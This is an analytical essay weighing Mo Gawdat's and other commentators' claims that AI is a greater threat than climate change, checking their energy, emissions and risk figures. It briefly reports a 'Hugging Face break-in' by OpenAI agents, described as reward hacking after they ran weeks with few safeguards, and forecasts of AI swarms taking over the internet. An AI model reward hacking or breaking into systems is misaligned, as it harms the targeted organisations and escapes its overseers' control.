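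He sounded more cautious at a technology conference in Barcelona that September. According to a summary of his talk on the Greek site Techblog (Vlachakis, 2026), Gawdat said that jobs were not disappearing as fast as reported in the headlines. Companies had mainly replaced call-centre workers, and several of those companies had lost money and customers and brought people back. Real uses of AI agents in business were still rare. He thought that the constant talk of AGI mostly helped companies that needed to raise money, and that waiting for AGI was the biggest mistake a business could make. AI only had to be better than the average colleague, and he said it already was.

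Even so, he predicted that the world would be unrecognisable by the end of 2027. He said ordinary experience lagged behind the headlines because people inside the industry live about a year ahead of everyone else. They had already seen results in mathematics, science and programming, he said, that would reach the public once the products became easier to use. His point about mathematics had some recent support. About two weeks earlier, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours.

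A one-year lag explains the job market less well. The companies that rehired call-centre staff had already adopted the technology and found that it did the work poorly. Better models may fix that, but the obstacle would still have been the quality of the work rather than slow adoption by the public.

His figures still change from one telling to the next. In 2025 he said that Emma.love, his start-up for helping people form relationships, would once have needed 350 developers. In Barcelona he said it would have taken about 400 engineers and four years.

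Gawdat's date for the upheaval has slipped less than the dates in such forecasts often do. In June 2023 he predicted it for 2025 or 2026, and more than three years later he predicts it for 2027. But "unrecognisable" is as vague as his earlier "incredibly disruptive", so in January 2028 people will probably disagree about whether he was right.

### What happened to the climate comparison

Others have continued to repeat the comparison. After the August 2025 interview, Red Hot Cyber's *Artificial intelligence will overwhelm us!* (2025) recalled that Gawdat had called AI a more serious emergency than climate change in an earlier episode. The article repeated his remark that AI was more likely to cause a global disruption but left out the two-year limit, which had run out two months before, so the prediction appeared open-ended.

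In his later statements, Gawdat usually describes climate change as a problem that money or AI could solve. According to Summify, a podcast summary site, he said in August 2025 that ending extreme poverty would take 10 to 12 per cent of the world's $2.71 trillion military budget, ending hunger would take less than 4 per cent, and a serious effort against climate change would take all of it. He was criticising military spending, not ranking climate change against AI. In his conversation with Info-Tech Research Group, he included climate change among the global problems that AI could solve.

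He went further in this direction in Baku, at a press conference during a business summit that ended on 1 December 2026. According to Kemelova (2026), in *Mo Gawdat Calls for Rethinking Education in Age of AI*, he said that AI could produce more with fewer resources and reduce the environmental impact of production. He said that people now had a chance to create "the ultimate abundance", and that the main obstacle was that those who run the present system have little reason to change it. He had already told Bartlett in 2023 that it was smarter to create out of abundance than out of scarcity. He also still spoke in terms of IQ, suggesting that teachers set students a "105 IQ task" without AI and a "250 IQ task" with it.

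His documentary does not seem to revive the comparison. He said in Barcelona that it would be out by the end of the year and that he had shown it to heads of state first. He may have meant a wider release, because Coyote PR's *AI Doc "Chasing Utopia" is hitting UK cinemas this May* had already announced screenings in selected British cinemas from 15 May. The announcement presents the film as an inquiry into what life with AI will be like, how people can benefit and what threats AI poses. *Chasing Utopia Review* (Hoad, 2026), in The Guardian, covers the film's treatment of automated warfare, mass surveillance and superintelligence, along with Gawdat's campaign for AI with empathy. Climate change appears in neither description. Gawdat does call AI "the absolute most important topic in your entire lifetime" in the film, but this ranks it above climate change only by implication.

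## What do climate and AI commentators say about the ranking?

Most commentators who compare AI with climate change argue about the general claim without answering Gawdat. Geoffrey Hinton made his comparison almost four weeks before Gawdat's interview. Writers who took up the subject in autumn 2026 were mostly reacting to newer events, such as the Hugging Face break-in and researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from the AI company Anthropic. Publications that named Gawdat tended to repeat his comparison without testing it. AI Magazine, for instance, remarked on how composed he sounded.

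Climate writers usually reject the ranking, because warming is already doing measurable harm or because they doubt that dangerous AI is close. Commentators who put AI first cite its speed and the lack of a known remedy. Some of them, including Hinton, make a weaker claim than Gawdat did.

### Measured harm and forecast harm

Margi Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, writes that soon after deadly floods in Nepal, her neighbours at a community gathering were looking at a meme that gave AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. She objects that climate change has "an enormous empirical record" of damage, whereas an AI catastrophe is still something people imagine.

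She also thinks the 10 per cent figure comes from a misreading. In a 2025 study, researchers asked 272 AI experts about severe harms over the next five years, but not about extinction. The experts gave many kinds of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of a "catastrophic outcome", defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

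Prideaux then applies the same definition to the climate. Economic losses that scientists attribute to climate change already total hundreds of billions of dollars, and one cause alone killed 96,893 people in a single year, according to one study. She finds it "galling" that people accept this threshold for AI after demanding decades of proof from climate scientists. Her comparison is stronger for economic losses than for deaths. At that rate, the one cause would take about ten years to kill a million people, twice the period the experts were asked about, though climate change also kills in other ways.

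Her explanation may be wrong, because another estimate matches the meme more closely. *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the risk of extinction this decade above 10 per cent. That was one insider's judgement, which is weaker evidence than a survey, but he was talking about extinction.

The best reply to Prideaux is that past harm is a poor guide to future harm, or to how much people lose by waiting. Climate scientists called for emissions cuts in the 1980s, when they had forecasts but little measured damage. Anyone who insisted on dealing with measured harm first would have ignored them. Still, those forecasts came from well-understood physics, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of how AI will develop, so Prideaux is right that people should have more confidence in the climate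 forecast. She does not deny the risk from AI, which she says "rolls my gut".

### Whether AGI is near

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026), six philosophers and computer scientists go further and argue that there is almost no risk of an AI apocalypse to weigh against warming. They address the warnings that followed Coxon's resignation, particularly a paper by Alan Chan, Hinton, fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others. Chan and colleagues predict that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028, which would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

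Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress also depends on hardware, data and training environments, any of which could become a bottleneck. Scientists may even need breakthroughs in understanding the mind. They say that no one has a precise plan for building AGI, and that if people don't know how to build a machine more intelligent than themselves, there is little reason to expect their machines to be able to. They conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of doom should be "vanishingly slim".

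That conclusion is much stronger than the argument for it. Unknown bottlenecks make the arrival of AGI uncertain, as the six say themselves, but that doesn't make it very unlikely, because someone who doesn't know whether a bottleneck exists can't be confident that it does. Their point about machines and makers is also weak, because AI has already solved mathematical problems that its makers could not. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months, which doesn't prove that AGI is near but does mean that expecting it isn't "baseless".

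The six are more persuasive about the Hugging Face break-in. They object to reports that the agents "went rogue", since that suggests intentions the models lack. In their view, the agents were reward hacking, which means completing a task in a way its designers did not intend. They hold OpenAI fully responsible because it had trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision.

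Gawdat could accept most of this. A company that runs powerful agents carelessly to keep up with its rivals is close to the human danger he describes. The harms that worry him most don't require AGI, so arguments that AGI isn't imminent are a stronger objection to Chan and colleagues than to him.

### What the AI race adds to warming

In the other half of their article, Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that the race to build AGI could hasten catastrophic and irreversible warming, because fossil fuels will supply most of the extra electricity. If they are right, AI and climate change are partly the same problem, and anyone who ranks AI first because of the race has a further reason to worry about the climate.

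The six take their main figures from two United Nations publications of 2026, and simplify both. One is a report on data centres, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026). The other is the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s annual Emissions Gap Report, summarised in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

| As the article gives it | What the UN source covers |
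|---|---|
| AI will use 3 per cent of global energy by 2030 | All data centres, at almost 3 per cent of electricity |
| Warming could reach 2.8°C by 2100 | The result of current policies |
| An 18 per cent cut in emissions this decade gives a "slim chance" of avoiding catastrophe | The cut needed by 2030 to limit peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100 |

The largest error is about energy. Aczel and colleagues projected that the world's data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 448 in 2025. They expected AI to account for about 40 per cent of that, or 378 terawatt-hours, which is roughly 1.2 per cent of the world's electricity. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so AI would use around a quarter of one per cent of all energy.

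The figure for warming is sound, but it depends on what governments do. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reported UNEP's lower estimate, which assumes countries keep their promises. PBS's *Global warming will exceed 1.5 degree limit, UN says in report* instead linked 2.6°C to governments' current policies. Both figures are well above the Paris goals.

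The third figure comes from UNEP's most ambitious pathway, which has a 66 per cent chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about an even chance of bringing it back to 1.5°C by 2100. Missing that figure would make the damage worse, but UNEP does not treat it as the point where catastrophe begins. In its summary, UNEP stresses that every additional fraction of a degree and every year above 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible change.

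Data centres have a real but small effect on total emissions. Aczel and colleagues estimated their carbon footprint at 189 million tonnes in 2025 and 399 million in 2030. The increase of 210 million tonnes is about 0.4 per cent of the 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases the world emitted in 2025. An 18 per cent cut in those emissions would remove about 10.5 billion tonnes, and the growth in data centre emissions would offset only 2 per cent of that.

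This estimate may be too low, because it assumes that electricity in 2030 will be about as clean as it is now. If coal supplied all the extra power, at roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the increase would be about 500 million tonnes, still less than 1 per cent of current emissions. Hopkins similarly concludes that the problem is "real" but "not the *main* event". He uses figures he attributes to the International Energy Agency, in which data centres produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide and might reach 1 per cent by 2030.

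Xing and Monck (2023) were more optimistic. In *AI emissions are fueling a new doomerism*, they argued that people who worried about AI's energy use were overlooking human ingenuity, and cited research that the energy intensity of data centres fell by around 20 per cent a year between 2010 and 2018. Both worked for an AI university, Xing as its president. Their argument now looks weaker, because the projected doubling of demand by 2030 suggests that efficiency is no longer keeping up. Aczel and colleagues also warn of a rebound effect, in which cheaper computing leads people to use so much more of it that total consumption rises.

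The local effects can be much larger than the global average. Data centres already use about 21 per cent of Ireland's electricity, according to Hopkins. This is a good reason to regulate where companies build them and what powers them, but AI's emissions do not settle which threat is worse. The shortfall in governments' climate pledges is far larger than AI's emissions. UNEP found that the latest pledges, from around two thirds of countries, would cut emissions by only 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 if fully carried out.

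### Refusing to choose

Bill McKibben ranks climate change first but also wants to stop AI. He wrote *The End of Nature* (1989), one of the first books on global warming for general readers. In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) calls the greenhouse effect "by far the biggest threat" that the world he was born into has faced, but says it is not the only one. He wants to "pull the plug" on AI as far as people still can, citing the electricity and water that data centres use, the threat to jobs, and the belief among serious people that AI might kill most or all of humanity.

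McKibben considers the greenhouse effect by far the bigger threat. It is hard to see why, since he also seems to accept that AI has a realistic chance of killing billions of people. Perhaps he is ranking the two by what they have done so far, while his demand to stop AI is about what it might do next. His deeper complaint is that AI takes the meaning out of being human, because people define themselves by struggling against their limits. He compares this to his sadness in 1989 that a warming planet no longer had any truly wild places. Gawdat similarly worries that people will lose their sense of purpose.

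Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI work, compared the two threats without putting either first. He told The Guardian in October 2023 that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, and must respond faster than it did to warming. He called for this urgency while continuing to build the technology. In *Is AI digital coal?*, the climate futurist Alex Steffen (2026) asks whether the methods people developed for thinking ahead about the climate can guide them through the AI crisis.

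Luna (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Climate Change*, describes a town hall on which threat is bigger, held at London Climate Action Week within weeks of Gawdat's interview. The panellists included a member of parliament, a technology founder and the head of sustainability at Rolls-Royce. Luna argues that the two issues are "not mutually exclusive", since AI can help predict extreme weather and save energy. Luna was writing for ClimateAi, whose name suggests that it has a stake in both fields and therefore a reason not to choose between them.

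Governments can work on both problems, but ministers have limited time and researchers have limited money, so they set priorities even if they refuse to publish a ranking. The possibility of doing both is therefore a stronger objection to a single overall ranking than to comparing what another year of work on each problem would achieve.

### Why some put AI first

In the Reuters interview that Insurance Journal carried in May 2023, Hinton said that he wouldn't like to devalue climate change, which was "a huge risk too", but that AI "might end up being more urgent". The headline on Daniel's report said that AI *is* a bigger threat, which Hinton had not said. A month later, Business Insider made Gawdat's words more definite in much the same way.

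His reason was that he could easily recommend what to do about climate change but had no such recommendation for AI. If people would just "stop burning carbon," he said, things would eventually be all right. He rejected a pause in AI development as "utterly unrealistic" because China would not join, and wanted developers to continue while putting comparable resources into safety.

This argument can support either ranking, because a known remedy is also a reason to work on climate change first. Hinton's conclusion makes more sense as a point about time. Nobody knows how long researchers will need to find a remedy that doesn't yet exist, so they should start early. In the formula from Lenton and colleagues, the reaction time τ for AI is unknown and might be very long. Hinton was also too relaxed about warming, because stopping emissions would not regrow an ice sheet within any period that matters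 to people now alive.

Jack Hopkins told his newsletter's readers that AI was a bigger priority than climate change, then decided that the statement was "too broad". He now says the real difference is time, which people miss when they argue about magnitude. "There is no version of 2027 where climate change ends civilization," he writes, whereas insiders talk about AI in terms of months. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had just warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI systems could be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast period ends in September 2027.

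Hopkins calls climate change a solved problem that people won't act on, and AI an unsolved one they are racing towards. He also raises the main objection to his view, that warming is measured while an AI catastrophe is a forecast made largely by people in the industry. He therefore refuses to call AI the bigger threat and says only that it is "SOONER".

But the threat that arrives sooner is not always more urgent. *Will AGI arrive before the worst climate tipping points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the world may commit itself to losing the West Antarctic ice sheet relatively early, though the melting will take a very long time. Hopkins is right that the damage happens slowly, but the decisions that cause it come sooner.

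His most original point is that AI may be the easier problem to fix. Cutting emissions requires every government to cooperate, but slowing AI might need agreement among only a few thousand people in about five companies, and three of those companies' leaders had just asked for someone to slow them down. This is hard to reconcile with his description of AI as an unsolved problem, unless he means two different remedies. Companies could agree to pause without knowing how to make a superintelligent system safe. Hinton's remark about China and Gawdat's prisoner's dilemma are reasons to doubt that they would agree.

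The Spectator makes the boldest claim for ranking AI as the greater threat in *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (4 September 2026). The article opens with a Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Ukraine. Human operators sent it, but an onboard chip chose the final target. The main argument is about extinction. The article cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the risk at 14.4 per cent on average, with a median of 5 per cent, and argues that a 5 per cent chance of losing everyone "very soon" is worse than losing many people over decades.

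The survey's 14.4 per cent is the average answer to a question about the next hundred years, so it does not support "very soon". The figure covers severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Amodei's figure of 25 per cent, which the article also quotes, was for things going "really, really badly".

If readers accept the survey, The Spectator's ranking holds even over a century. A 5 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million. For climate change, the article uses a World Health Organization estimate of 250,000 extra deaths a year, or 25 million over a century. That estimate leaves out many ways in which warming kills, but it would have to be 16 times too low to close the gap. On these figures, climate change would come first only if the chance of extinction from AI were below about 0.3 per cent. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether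 Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that the risk is vanishingly small.

Gawdat and The Spectator agree on the ranking for nearly opposite reasons. He can't use The Spectator's argument, because he rules out extermination by machines in the coming decades. The drone is closer to his own case, since people built, armed and sent it.

### Attention and public opinion

The Spectator complained that the press was obsessed with the weather and ignored AI, counting 156 articles about hosepipe bans in one weekend. Seven weeks later, Prideaux complained that people were captivated by AI and had forgotten the floods. Both may have been right at the time, because Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed it came between the two complaints. By 12 October the comparison was a mainstream news story. Chico Harlan's report in The Star, *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026),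 described both threats as frightening and caused by humans, and said that one of them had "raced to the forefront of the global conversation".

In April 2023, shortly before Gawdat's interview, the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about various possible causes of human extinction. About two thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons, just over half about climate change and around 46 per cent about AI. People could choose as many dangers as they liked, so they didn't have to rank AI against climate change. The poll covered only extinction, and it is too old to reflect any effect of the events of 2026.
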